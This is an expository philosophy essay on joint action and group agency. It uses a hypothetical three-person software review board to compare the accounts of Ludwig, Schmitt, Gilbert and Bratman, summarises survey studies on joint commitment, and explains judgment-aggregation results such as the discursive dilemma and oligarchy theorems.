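On the first reading there could be three releases, while on the second there is only one. In both, *x* stands for an individual, so neither reading refers to a group agent. Ludwig adds that nobody outside the group is an agent of the event. If one person builds the front half of a house and Jack builds the back half, neither can say "I built the house," but together they can say "we built it." Likewise, no reviewer can say "I released the software," but the three together can say "we released it."

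Ludwig lists four ways to be an agent of an event. A person may do it directly, cause it, do something that includes it, or do something that helps to constitute it. The moves in a game of chess, for example, constitute the game rather than cause it. Approvals are often like this, because the company's rule makes three of them count as a decision to release.

On this account, the factory managers killed the fish together, just as many people together cause environmental damage that none of them intends. The managers therefore did something jointly under both strict joint agency and the collective reading. They differ from a group with a shared aim only in that such a group does something together intentionally.

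The two approaches disagree when there are more contributions than necessary. Ludwig imagines a firing squad of ten in which any two shots would have killed the prisoner. He denies that the two men on the right killed him, because the other eight were also agents of the death. By the same reasoning, if three reviewers approve under the two-of-three rule, Ludwig would say that all three released the software. Under strict joint agency, each pair released it, but the trio did not.

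Ludwig defends his answer by comparing the shots to several people crushing a can with more force than they need, where the total force crushes it. The comparison works less well for votes, because a third approval adds nothing once two are enough. But if the approvals constitute the decision, as moves constitute a game, he can still count the third reviewer as one of its agents. Counting the third reviewer fits better with how people ordinarily talk about a vote.

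Ludwig's 2007 argument covers only plural subjects such as "we" and "the reviewers", though he expects a similar analysis to work for singular names such as "the board" or "General Motors". This gap is important because a board can keep its name while its members change.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

The company's customers will probably say that the company released the software, although most of its employees had no part in the review. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) explains such sentences by showing how one party's act can count as another's. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy, and when the US Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. If the company has authorized the three reviewers to release software, their approvals can count as the company's release in the same way.

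In the 2007 paper, Ludwig explains how the members of a group can be agents of what their representative does. Some members appoint her, others give her directions, and others accept, as a condition of belonging, that somebody may speak for them. He admits that this won't cover everybody, since a new employee may know nothing about the arrangement and later protest that the representative doesn't speak for her. Ludwig thinks that in such cases we are either idealizing or referring only to the smaller group that makes the policy.

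Ludwig's account has an awkward consequence when a representative uses her own judgment. Suppose you give a lawyer power of attorney and pay no attention to what she does. If she sells some of your shares, you have sold them, but Ludwig says you didn't sell those particular shares intentionally. He thinks the same is true of groups. So if the people who run the company leave every release to the reviewers, they release the software through the reviewers without doing so intentionally, although they take responsibility for it within limits. That is hard to accept when the company has advertised the release and plans to profit from it. Ludwig could reply that its managers intended there to be releases of this general kind, but many people would say the company meant to make this one.

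### Schmitt's denial that there are joint agents

Frederick Schmitt agrees that there are no group agents over and above individuals, but concludes that, strictly speaking, there are no joint actions either. Popescu (2020) sets out his argument in *On Agency and Joint Action*. On his view, an action is joint only if an agent that isn't an individual performs it from its own intention to perform it. To have an intention, an agent needs beliefs about its ends, as well as motives and a will. A pair of people carrying a sofa has none of these over and above what each person has, so there is no joint agent to perform the action.

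It would follow that the three reviewers never jointly released anything. Schmitt doesn't want us to stop using such sentences, because talking as if there were joint agents is efficient. But he denies that an agreement between the participants would make the joint agent real. If two people agree to move a sofa, their agreement is itself supposed to be a joint act, so on his view both the agreement and the obligations it creates are only apparent.

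Popescu objects to Schmitt's requirement that an agent have a complex system of beliefs. She thinks a collective could be an agent with a more limited set that rests on its members' beliefs. But Bratman and Ludwig don't need to defend joint agents, because they reject Schmitt's starting point. If "they moved the sofa" means that there was one event of which each of them was an agent, it can be literally true even though the pair has no mind of its own.

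Schmitt rejects views of this type. According to Popescu, he holds that individual agents and the relations between them are neither necessary nor sufficient for joint action. But his alternative implies that, strictly speaking, no two people have ever carried a sofa upstairs together. We have much better evidence that people do this than we have for the principle that only a joint agent can perform a joint action, so it seems more reasonable to give up the principle.

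### Two ways to run the review

Suppose the company gives each reviewer a checklist for her own area. The security reviewer certifies that the software passes the security tests, and her colleagues do the same for safety and product quality. None of them has a view on whether the company should release the software. When the third certificate arrives, a program releases it.

In another company, the reviewers plan the release together. They choose a date and decide which faults the engineers must repair first. When the safety reviewer finds a new fault, the product reviewer postpones the announcement, and the security reviewer checks that the repair hasn't created a way for attackers to get in. All three then approve.

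The votes are the same in both companies, and each approval is essential. The table shows how the other conditions apply.

| Condition | Separate certificates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| The three choices guarantee the release, and each is essential | Yes | Yes |
| Each intends that they release the software | No | Yes |
| Each intends this to happen by way of the others' intentions | No | Yes |
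| Each intends that their plans mesh and that they respond to one another | No | Yes |
| The intentions to release depend on each other | No, since nobody has one | Yes |
| Common knowledge | Of the procedure, at most | Of the procedure and the shared intention |
| One release with three agents (Ludwig) | Yes | Yes |
| They released it together intentionally | No | Yes |

The reviewers with separate certificates fail Bratman's first condition. The security reviewer intends to report accurately on security, and she would still have done what she set out to do if the company cancelled the release. She resembles Searle's business school graduates, who may be right that their separate efforts have a good result but don't intend to produce it together. On Ludwig's account, the three reviewers released the software together, but only in the sense that the managers killed the fish together.

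The reviewers who plan together meet all the conditions, but it is hard to say when they start to meet them. On Bratman's account, an intention resists reconsideration, whereas a good reviewer should stay ready to refuse until she has finished her checks. If she already intends that they release the software, she may not look very hard for reasons to stop it, but until she does intend it, the reviewers don't share an intention to release. The easiest solution is for them to share a conditional intention from the beginning, to release the software if all three find it ready.

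Ludwig uses conditional intentions to explain how committees act. In his example, a university committee votes three to two to recommend a colleague for tenure. The two who voted against her didn't want this result, but all five intended to recommend her if the majority was in favor and to recommend against her otherwise. Ludwig says that after the vote, the whole committee intends to recommend tenure. This is a strained description of the two who lost, since they may still hope that the university turns her down. But they did intend the committee to reach its recommendation by majority vote.

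Seumas Miller's work on voting suggests a similar position between the two companies. In an article in *Joint Commitment* (2015), a journal issue on collective intentionality, Miller treats democratic voting as a "joint institutional mechanism", a concept he builds from that of joint action. Popescu describes a joint action, in Miller's sense, as individual actions that depend on one another and aim at a common end. Miller's *Joint Epistemic Action* also applies the idea of a joint mechanism to financial benchmarks, including LIBOR, an interest rate formerly calculated from figures that banks submitted. He calls his approach relational individualism because it explains joint action through individuals and the relations between them.

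Suppose the three reviewers still certify only their own areas, but each does so in order for the three results together to settle whether the software is released. None of them plans the release or helps the others with their work. But they share an end, which is to reach a sound decision by this procedure. On Miller's view that could be enough for joint action, and on Ludwig's it could mean that they release the software intentionally if all three certify it. Bratman's conditions fit the decision better than the release, because the reviewers intend to decide together but leave the outcome open. Even the decision may not meet those conditions, since people who work separately may not respond to one another in the way he describes.

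A unanimity rule leaves no outvoted minority when a release passes, but reviewers who approved can still be overruled when one fails. Suppose the security and safety reviewers approve a release and the product reviewer refuses. In terms of control, she alone blocked it. But if all three had agreed to release only with three approvals, Ludwig's treatment of the tenure committee implies that all three intentionally decided against the release, including the two who voted for it.

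Ludwig says that a political party can boycott an election and then truthfully claim that it wasn't part of the group that elected the president. A reviewer can't avoid having a part in a failed release by staying away, since her absence is enough to block it.

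## The case that joint commitment makes one body of many

Suppose the three reviewers meet on Monday and agree to release the software on Friday. On Wednesday the safety reviewer privately changes her mind. She no longer intends that they release it, so the reviewers no longer meet Bratman's conditions for a shared intention. Margaret Gilbert would say that the three still intend to release the software, because on her theory they are jointly committed to it, and one person can't cancel a joint commitment by changing her mind.

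Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that joint commitment makes one body of many, using a story about Queenie and Rom, who are walking to a nearby town to shop. Partway there, Queenie says she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to feel that she can't just decide that, though he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. Gilbert's explanation is that people can drop their personal intentions at will, but the plan to go shopping belongs to both of them. She concludes that a shared intention can't be built out of personal ones.

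### How people commit themselves jointly

In the basic case, each person openly expresses her readiness to be committed together with the others. When it is common knowledge that they have all done so, they all become committed at the same time. Gilbert has in mind a single commitment with several authors. An exchange of conditional promises, in which the security reviewer commits herself provided that the safety reviewer does too, would instead give each of them a commitment of her own. Joint commitment doesn't require a formal agreement. If somebody tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, they already share an intention to go.

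What people commit themselves to is doing something "as a body", which can include intending, believing or accepting a rule. Gilbert's definition of a shared intention is therefore short:

People together intend to do A exactly when they have a joint commitment to intend, as one body, to do it.

Roughly, the members must speak and act, as far as they can, as a single body that intends to do A would. If the reviewers are committed to a Friday release, the product reviewer shouldn't tell customers to expect it next month.

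Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", by which she means only that they are jointly committed. She says that several people can be a single body only to the extent that they manage to imitate one. *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* describes how Bratman could explain why the likeness to one person is limited. One person's plan belongs to a complex web of her other attitudes, which marks the boundaries of her mind. A shared plan generally has no such web, so it is not evidence of a further mind. The three reviewers can therefore be obligated to act like one agent without there being a fourth agent.

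### What the members owe one another

If the product reviewer tells customers that the release is off, her colleagues can demand that she stop, and can rebuke her. A stranger who overheard her couldn't, or at least not in the same way. Gilbert's explanation is that each reviewer helped to determine what all three ought to do, so each has the standing to demand that the others do it and to rebuke them if they don't. She takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that to demand something with standing is to demand it as one's own. By committing themselves, the reviewers have together laid claim to what each of them will do on Friday.

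Having the standing to rebuke someone doesn't make it right to do so. If a rebuke would make Queenie seriously ill, Rom should probably keep quiet. Gilbert also separates these obligations from moral ones. She thinks two people who plan a crime owe each other their parts in it, even though neither ought to go through with it.

Gilbert's account also implies that a group can intend something that none of its members intends. Suppose Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned finds the climb too hard and privately decides to stop halfway, and Olive has privately given up too. Olive tells a friend they meet that they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, because neither has told the other about giving up. She treats belief in the same way, so a review board could believe as a body that the software is safe even if every reviewer privately doubted it.

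### Where unanimity comes in

Everyone must take part in creating a joint commitment and, unless they have some other understanding, in ending it. This might suggest that a unanimity rule is what makes the reviewers one body.

But a group can also commit itself to a way of making decisions. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) contrasts the basic case with one in which people openly express their readiness to be committed, within limits, through a particular process. Gilbert's example is a group that lets one member decide, and majority voting works the same way. If all three reviewers accept the two-of-three rule and two of them then outvote the security reviewer, she is as committed to the release as they are. Ludwig's treatment of the tenure committee implied that the two members who voted against the candidate intended to recommend her. Gilbert's account of outvoted members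 seems better, because she can say that the recommendation binds them whatever they intend.

Unanimous voting on each release is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a joint commitment. The reviewers who fill in separate forms, unaware of each other, express nothing to one another, so they make no joint commitment, even though the release needs approval from each of them.

The reviewers who certify only their own areas are a harder case, because they may know the procedure and see each other's certificates. Suppose the product reviewer never completes her certificate. Her manager can complain, because she owes the company her work. But the security reviewer probably can't demand the certificate as something owed to *her*, since the two never undertook anything together. If she can't, all three could sign and satisfy the unanimity rule without becoming a plural subject.

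In another company, the same three signatures might create a joint commitment. If the reviewers had met, and each understood that by signing she was joining the others in a decision, they would express their readiness to commit together by signing. An outsider who saw only the rule and the signatures couldn't tell whether the reviewers had made a joint commitment.

### A reviewer who changes her mind

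On Monday, before she approved, the safety reviewer could have vetoed the software's release without wronging anyone, because there was no commitment to it yet. By Wednesday all three have approved. If they are now jointly committed, she can still refuse to cooperate, or even stop the release if the company's system lets her, but doing so would break the commitment rather than end it.

Before the third approval, any one reviewer could block the software's release. Once all three have approved, ending the commitment also requires everyone's agreement, so a reviewer who wants to withdraw can't do so if either of the others declines to end it.

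Gilbert's theory also allows people to agree on other terms. Queenie and Rom could have agreed in advance that she could stop whenever she liked. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together on the understanding that they'll continue only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can leave without asking. Similarly, if a company tells its reviewers that any of them may withdraw an approval until the software is released, the safety reviewer would wrong nobody by withdrawing on Wednesday.

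Without such an understanding, it matters why she changed her mind. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* argues that unexpected events can dissolve a joint commitment. A serious flaw discovered on Wednesday might do that, but second thoughts about Monday's test results probably wouldn't. If the flaw could injure people, she should try to stop the release whether or not her colleagues agree. Gilbert can accept this, since a joint commitment settles only what people ought to do if all else is equal. Her colleagues would still have the standing to rebuke her, but they would be wrong to do so.

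### Is the theory circular?

People create a joint commitment together. If creating one is itself a joint action, Gilbert has explained one joint action by means of another. Schmitt's point that an agreement is supposed to be a joint act suggests the same worry. Gilbert can answer with her basic case, in which each expression of readiness is one person's act, and the commitment exists once everyone has expressed readiness and everyone knows this.

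A difficulty remains about what each person is ready for. The security reviewer expresses readiness to be *jointly* committed, so she must already have some idea of what that is, and Gilbert denies that we can break the idea down into individual commitments. *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2021) describes joint commitments as primitive in her theory. The theory therefore gives limited help to someone who finds the notion obscure, though it isn't viciously circular. Gilbert argues that she didn't invent the notion to solve one problem, because it also accounts for agreements, social conventions and group beliefs.

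### Can an intention survive when nobody has it?

In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs finds the story about the hikers somewhat persuasive but rejects Gilbert's conclusion. Roelofs says that once Ned and Olive have both given up, mainly their binding commitment to each other survives. The objection is serious because we normally use intentions to predict what people will do, and anyone who knew what Ned and Olive were thinking would predict that they'd stop halfway.

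In reply, Gilbert points out that as soon as people agree to do something, they can truly say "we intend to do it", and that Bratman accepts that an agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties personally intend to keep it. She also argues that a collective goal can move people who don't share it personally. For example, "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why I am rushing forward.

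The second reply is better. A reviewer who has lost faith in the release may still help to prepare it because she owes that to her colleagues, and then the commitment leads her to act much as an intention would. But if all three have decided to do nothing, it seems more accurate to say, as Roelofs does, that they are bound to release software they don't intend to release.

Roelofs has a similar doubt about group belief. Joint beliefs in Gilbert's sense look more like acceptances than beliefs, because people take them up voluntarily and with goals in mind. If a board declares the software safe while all its members doubt that it is, the board has adopted a position, and calling this a belief may mislead anyone who wants to know how safe the software is.

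The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela takes a position between Gilbert's and Bratman's. He distinguishes people who cooperate for their own reasons, in the "I-mode", from people who think and act as members of a group, for the group's reasons, in the "we-mode". A reviewer in the we-mode asks what the board should do, not just whether the release suits her. But an account that Tuomela published with Kaarlo Miller in 1988, like Bratman's, relies on each participant's intention to contribute, and the hikers have no such intention. If Gilbert is right about them, her example counts against both accounts.

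### Do people think they need permission to leave?

Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but thinks these come from familiar sources such as promises. He imagines two singers who value their duets, though each publicly reserves the right to change her mind. Gilbert replies that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. But one could suppose such an agreement behind almost any counterexample.

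In another case, someone gets you to agree to play tennis with him by threatening to blow up your house. Bratman thinks the person who made the threat isn't entitled to have you turn up. Gilbert thinks you owe him the game, in her sense of "owe", although you may be right to stay at home.

Since both philosophers rely on intuition, surveys can at least test whether other people share their intuitions. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2019), in *Normativity in joint action*, gave 171 American adults a story in which two people walk down Fifth Avenue until one of them turns off. Some participants read that the two merely happened to be side by side, and others read that they had spotted each other and were chatting. The second group thought the person leaving had a much stronger obligation to say they were leaving. That counts against the view that people can act together and owe each other nothing.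 But, as *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports, the researchers acknowledged that the result doesn't directly support Gilbert, who thinks people who act together need each other's agreement to leave.

In 2021 Gomez-Lavin and Rachar therefore asked 214 people whether the walker who turns off has to seek permission, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("totally"). They also added a version in which the walkers exchange promises. Löhr (2022) criticized their conclusions in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, partly because they had asked whether people "have to" seek permission but only whether they "should" give notice, which may have made the permission question sound more demanding. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) asked 101 new participants the permission question with "should" instead of "have to". The table gives the median answers.

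| Version of the story | Were they acting together? (2021) | Have to seek permission? (2021) | Should seek permission? (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They happen to walk side by side | 1 | 0 | not asked |
| They spot each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| They also laugh and keep pace | 4 | 1 | not asked |
| They exchange promises | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The change of wording made no significant difference. People who read about the friendlier walk thought the pair were as much together as walkers who had made promises, but most saw little need for permission. In a further experiment with 192 people, which used the version where the walkers chat, the median was 5 for giving notice and 1 for seeking permission.

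Löhr also suggested that people may overlook a duty to ask when the other person would be obliged to say yes. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that a pupil who walks out of class can't excuse himself by saying the teacher always gives permission. They had earlier admitted a different weakness, that someone who announces she is leaving may be implicitly asking for permission.

The newest results are kinder to Gilbert. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, gave 326 people stories about a cash machine. In one, two thieves are breaking into it at night when the one holding the bag suddenly walks out. The median for needing permission was 2, against 0 in a version where two people separately help themselves to cash from a faulty machine. It rose to 3 when the thieves had promised each other to carry out the theft, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.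 When two people were instead collecting the spilled cash to return it to the bank, the median was only 0.5, which wasn't significantly above the figure for people acting separately. (Nor was the duty to give notice, although the article's discussion says that it was.)

The researchers suggest that the stakes may explain the difference, or that readers assumed the thieves had planned the job together. Either would matter for software, because a release can have high stakes and reviewers often plan it. A walk down Fifth Avenue is neither high-stakes nor planned, so the surveys may understate what people would say about a review board. However, none of these stories involves a vote.

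Some of the evidence about children supports the same conclusion as the answers about promises. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes an experiment in which an adult unexpectedly stopped playing a game. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring the adult back if the adult had explicitly invited them to play together, but two-year-olds didn't. The reason for leaving may matter less at age three, since three-year-olds in *Should I stay or should I go?* reacted no differently when a partner left to help someone in distress than when the partner left to have fun.

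Gilbert regards promises as a special kind of joint commitment, so she could count the high scores in the versions with a promise as support for her theory. But then her theory fits promising better than it fits acting together in general, as Gomez-Lavin and Rachar argue. If the reviewers told each other on Monday that they would release on Friday, the safety reviewer has a reason to ask her colleagues before backing out. If they only signed their own certificates, she may owe them no more than a warning.

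## The case that a group agent needs judgments of its own

If the three reviewers are jointly committed to a Friday release, it is clear what they ought to do on Friday. It is less clear what the board thinks about next month's release, or what it would do if an attacker broke into the system on Thursday. On Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, which Pettit restates in *Five elements of group agency*, a group is an agent only if such questions have answers. It must represent how things are, have aims, and be organized to act on those aims in light of its representations. Pettit and David Schweikard argued in 2006 that people can act jointly without being organized in this way, as the strangers who rescue the drowning child do.

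The representations also have to be consistent. Someone who believed that the software was secure, that it was safe, and that it was not both couldn't use those beliefs to decide anything. List and Pettit hold groups to the same standard, within a meeting and from one meeting to the next. Giving each of the three reviewers a veto doesn't guarantee that a board will meet this standard, and whether it helps depends on what the reviewers vote on.

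### What remains when a member leaves

A group agent can remain the same agent when a member leaves, but a set of signers becomes a different set. Pettit requires a group agent to have a settled way of updating its attitudes that doesn't depend on who its current members are.

Suppose the reviewers agree in March that no release may store passwords unencrypted. The safety reviewer leaves in April, and her successor thinks the rule is too strict. If the board's view is only whatever its current members agree on, the board stops having a view about passwords when she arrives, although nobody has offered a new argument. If the board is a group agent, the March judgment stands until the board revises it by its own procedure. The new reviewer can try to persuade her colleagues, but in the meantime she has to apply the rule. After enough departures, the board might be applying a judgment that none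 of its current members would have made.

But a group agent doesn't have to last long. Pettit allows that a group can be an agent even if it dissolves before revising anything, provided it was organized to make revisions. A board that meets only once could therefore be an agent, and three people might sign releases together for years without forming one.

### How majorities contradict themselves

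The company's policy allows a release if and only if its security and safety are both adequate. The security reviewer has found a weakness in the login page but has no complaint about safety. The safety reviewer thinks the software could hurt its users but is satisfied with its security. The product reviewer is satisfied with both.

| | Security is adequate | Safety is adequate | Both are adequate |
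|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Safety reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Product reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Unanimity | no judgment | no judgment | no judgment |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but if the board adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that security is adequate, that safety is adequate, and that they are not both adequate. This happens because a different pair of reviewers forms the majority on each of the first two questions, and only the product reviewer belongs to both pairs.

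Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses Kornhauser and Sager's example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two legal questions and derive the verdict from the results.

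Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

### What unanimity leaves undecided

If the board accepts a statement only when all three reviewers accept it, it accepts nothing in the table. One reviewer disagrees that security is adequate and the other two disagree that it is inadequate, so the board accepts neither statement. The same goes for safety and for the release as a whole. List and Pettit distinguish between failing to accept a statement and accepting its negation. Someone who has never looked at the login page doesn't accept that it is secure, but she may not think it is insecure either.

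The board's judgments are the ones that all the reviewers' own sets of judgments have in common:

Judgments of the board = *J*₁ ∩ *J*₂ ∩ *J*₃

As List and Pettit do, assume that each reviewer's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under deduction. Complete means that for every statement on the agenda, she accepts either the statement or its negation. Closed under deduction means that she accepts whatever follows from the things she accepts, if it is on the agenda. The board's judgments then have two of these properties:

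- They are consistent. The security reviewer accepts everything that the board accepts, and since her judgments don't contradict each other, no selection from them can.
- They are closed under deduction. If one statement follows from others that the board accepts, each reviewer accepts those others and therefore accepts what follows. All three accept it, so the board does too.

A unanimous board's judgments aren't complete, because when two reviewers disagree about a statement, the board accepts neither the statement nor its negation. Belnap and Perloff also define a group's choice as an intersection, but in their logic adding people can only increase what the group guarantees, whereas adding a reviewer to a unanimous board can only reduce what it accepts.

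List and Pettit think most groups that could decide only when their members agreed would be in "a state of suspended animation". That overstates the problem for a company that can keep using its old software. Even so, when this board blocks a release, it hasn't necessarily judged the release unready, so the block doesn't express a judgment of the board's own.

A lower threshold helps only in larger groups. List and Pettit report List's theorem about groups that vote on *k* statements, counting a statement and its negation as one. If accepting a statement takes more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, the group's judgments are always consistent. For the three statements in the table, that means more than two-thirds, so ten reviewers would need seven votes, but three reviewers would still need all three. The ten reviewers' judgments would be consistent but might not be closed under deduction.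 They could accept, by seven votes each, that security is adequate and that safety is adequate, without accepting that both are, since as few as four of them might believe both.

### When silence counts as "no"

A board can leave a question open, but the company must either release the software or not, so it treats anything less than three approvals as a refusal. It might treat the reviewers' other judgments the same way, counting security as inadequate unless all three say it is adequate.

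This works for requirements joined by "and". In the example, the board now holds that security is inadequate, that safety is inadequate, and that they are not both adequate. These judgments are consistent. No other combination of votes would produce a contradiction either, because if the board denies that both are adequate, at least one reviewer must deny it. That reviewer thinks one of the two is inadequate, and her objection is enough for the board to think so too. But the result is oddly pessimistic, because the board holds that security and safety are both inadequate, which none of its members believes.

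Requirements joined by "or" cause more trouble. Engineers have written two fixes, A and B, for a serious fault in the current version. The fixes conflict, so the company can ship only one. All three reviewers insist that the next version include one of the fixes. The security and product reviewers choose fix A, and the safety reviewer chooses fix B. In the table, "yes" means that a reviewer accepts the statement as part of the plan.

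| | Fix A ships | Fix B ships | Fix A or fix B ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviewer | yes | no | yes |
| Safety reviewer | no | yes | yes |
| Product reviewer | yes | no | yes |
| Unanimity | no judgment | no judgment | yes |
| Unanimity, with silence as "no" | no | no | yes |

Under plain unanimity, the board's position is incomplete but sensible, because it has settled that one of the fixes will ship but not which. Once silence counts as "no", the board rejects both fix A and fix B, although it has unanimously accepted that one of them will ship. If the company acts on the two rejections, customers keep the fault, the one result every reviewer had ruled out. It doesn't help to say, with Hobbes, that a divided assembly has in effect decided to wait, since the reviewers agree that they mustn't wait.

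The company could solve this particular case by changing the default to shipping fix A unless all three reviewers prefer fix B. But somebody has to notice that the usual default contradicts what the board has agreed, and under a rule that only counts approvals, nobody has that job.

### The impossibility theorem

Someone might hope to find a cleverer procedure that avoids both contradiction and silence. List and Pettit prove that no procedure always does so if it meets three conditions:

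- Universal domain: it works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

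The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two logically independent statements, the statement that both are true, and its negation. No procedure that satisfies the three conditions always gives such a group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.

The reviewers' first disagreement is enough to prove this for a board of three. Two of them accept that security is adequate, two accept that safety is adequate, and two accept that they are not both adequate. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that it matters in the same way for each statement. The board must therefore accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, closure under deduction commits it to saying that both are adequate, and it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both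 are adequate, because it doesn't accept the negation. But then it must also accept that security is adequate, which it doesn't. (In a group with an even number of members, half may think that both are adequate and half may not. The group must then accept both the statement and its negation, or neither.)

The unanimity rule satisfies all three conditions but not completeness. Treating a lack of unanimity as a "no" restores completeness but violates systematicity, because it takes all three reviewers to establish that security is adequate and only one to establish that it isn't.

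Systematicity is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It prevents a board from deriving its judgment about the release from its judgments about security and safety, even though most people would expect a review to work that way.

### What happens without completeness

Nobody has an opinion about everything, which seems a good reason to drop the completeness requirement. Peter Gärdenfors, quoted in Dietrich and List's *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (2006), called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption" for individuals and groups alike. But dropping it leads to what these theorists call an oligarchy, in which the group accepts a statement exactly when everyone in a fixed set of people accepts it. Each of these oligarchs has a veto over the group's judgments, and nobody else's opinion counts.

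The three reviewers are the company's oligarchs on releases. Within the board, the unanimity rule is the oligarchy that includes every member.

The oldest of these results is about preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few plausible conditions, only a dictatorship can always combine individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C.) In 1969 Allan Gibbard required only the group's strict preferences, not its indifference, to be transitive. He found that the rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions are then the oligarchies.

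Gärdenfors proved the first such result about judgments in 2006. He required the group's judgments to be consistent and closed under deduction, but didn't require them to be complete. He showed that the rule must then be at least weakly oligarchic, meaning that the group accepts everything the oligarchs agree on but may also accept other things. His proof relies on an infinite agenda with very rich logical connections. Dietrich and List make much weaker assumptions. They don't require the group to be consistent, because this follows from their other conditions. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman independently proved closely related results, which they circulated in a 2006 paper on groups whose members may abstain.

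| Result | What the group's attitudes must satisfy | Main conditions on the rule | Agenda | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | transitive strict preferences | Arrow's other conditions | three or more options to rank | oligarchies |
| Gärdenfors | consistency and closure | each judgment depends only on the members' views of that statement and its negation | infinite and logically rich | weak oligarchies |
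| Dietrich and List, first theorem | closure | universal domain, systematicity, unanimity preservation | "security", "safety" and "both" are enough | oligarchies |
| Dietrich and List, second theorem | closure | universal domain, independence, unanimity preservation | more tightly connected, such as rankings of three options | oligarchies |

Unanimity preservation means that if all the members have exactly the same judgments, the group adopts them. Independence is a weaker form of systematicity. The group still decides each statement based only on the members' views on that statement, but it may use different methods for different statements.

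Dietrich and List's first theorem requires the agenda to contain at least three statements that can't all be true, although any smaller selection of them can. It also requires a set of this kind that becomes consistent when an even number of its statements are replaced by their negations. The statements "security is adequate", "safety is adequate" and "they are not both adequate" meet both conditions. Any two can be true together, and negating the first two leaves a consistent description of the software.

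The second theorem applies only if a chain of reasoning leads from every statement on the agenda to every other. Each step may also use other statements from the agenda. The small agenda about security and safety doesn't qualify, because no such chain leads from a negative statement to a positive one. That is why counting silence as "no" could work there without contradiction.

With three possible fixes, the second theorem does apply. Dietrich and List apply it to a group voting on who belongs to a social group, given that at least one person does and at least one doesn't. The same problem arises with fixes A, B and C if at least one must ship but not all of them can. Suppose the company ships fix A unless all three reviewers reject it, and ships B or C only if all three approve. If two reviewers want only B and the third wants only C, all three reject A, and neither B nor C gets three votes.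 No fix ships, although everyone agreed that one must. Changing the default won't help in general, because the only issue-by-issue rules that meet the theorem's conditions are oligarchies, and an oligarchy leaves questions open unless it has a single member.

These results are partly a defense of the unanimity rule. Unanimity is the only rule that treats the board's members equally and satisfies the conditions of either of Dietrich and List's theorems. If the board insists on completeness instead, only dictatorships are left. To treat its members equally and still answer every question, the board therefore has to stop deciding every question separately.

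### Voting on the reasons first

The most common remedy is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. In the reviewers' first disagreement, one majority accepts that security is adequate and another accepts that safety is, so the release goes out. The board's judgments are consistent and it can explain its decision, but it has overruled the security reviewer about security and the safety reviewer about safety.

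With three premises, this method can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, and the employees give up the rise although none of them wants to. Similarly, if the reviewers added product quality as a third requirement and each rejected only her own area, the board would release software that all three would have refused.

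A group also has to agree on which statements are premises, and List and Pettit point out that nothing determines this in advance. One reviewer may conclude that a release is safe because the tests are adequate. Another may be so sure the release is dangerous that she concludes something must be wrong with the tests. A written policy that lists the release criteria settles this for most purposes, which gives a review board an advantage over a political party.

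The company could also let each reviewer decide the premise she knows most about. This gives up anonymity as well as systematicity, but it produces complete and consistent judgments about security, safety and the release. The company with separate certificates already works this way. Its reviewers have no shared intention to release the software, yet their judgments are more coherent than those of colleagues who plan everything jointly and vote on each question. However, under this method the company can release software that no reviewer thinks is ready, because all three will sign if each is satisfied with her own area but worried about somebody else's.

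### Deliberation and short agendas

Perhaps the reviewers should talk until they agree, though they don't need to agree completely. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority voting avoids the paradox if the members' judgments have "unidimensional alignment", which means that the members can stand in a line so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the majority on every statement agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's judgments are as consistent as hers.

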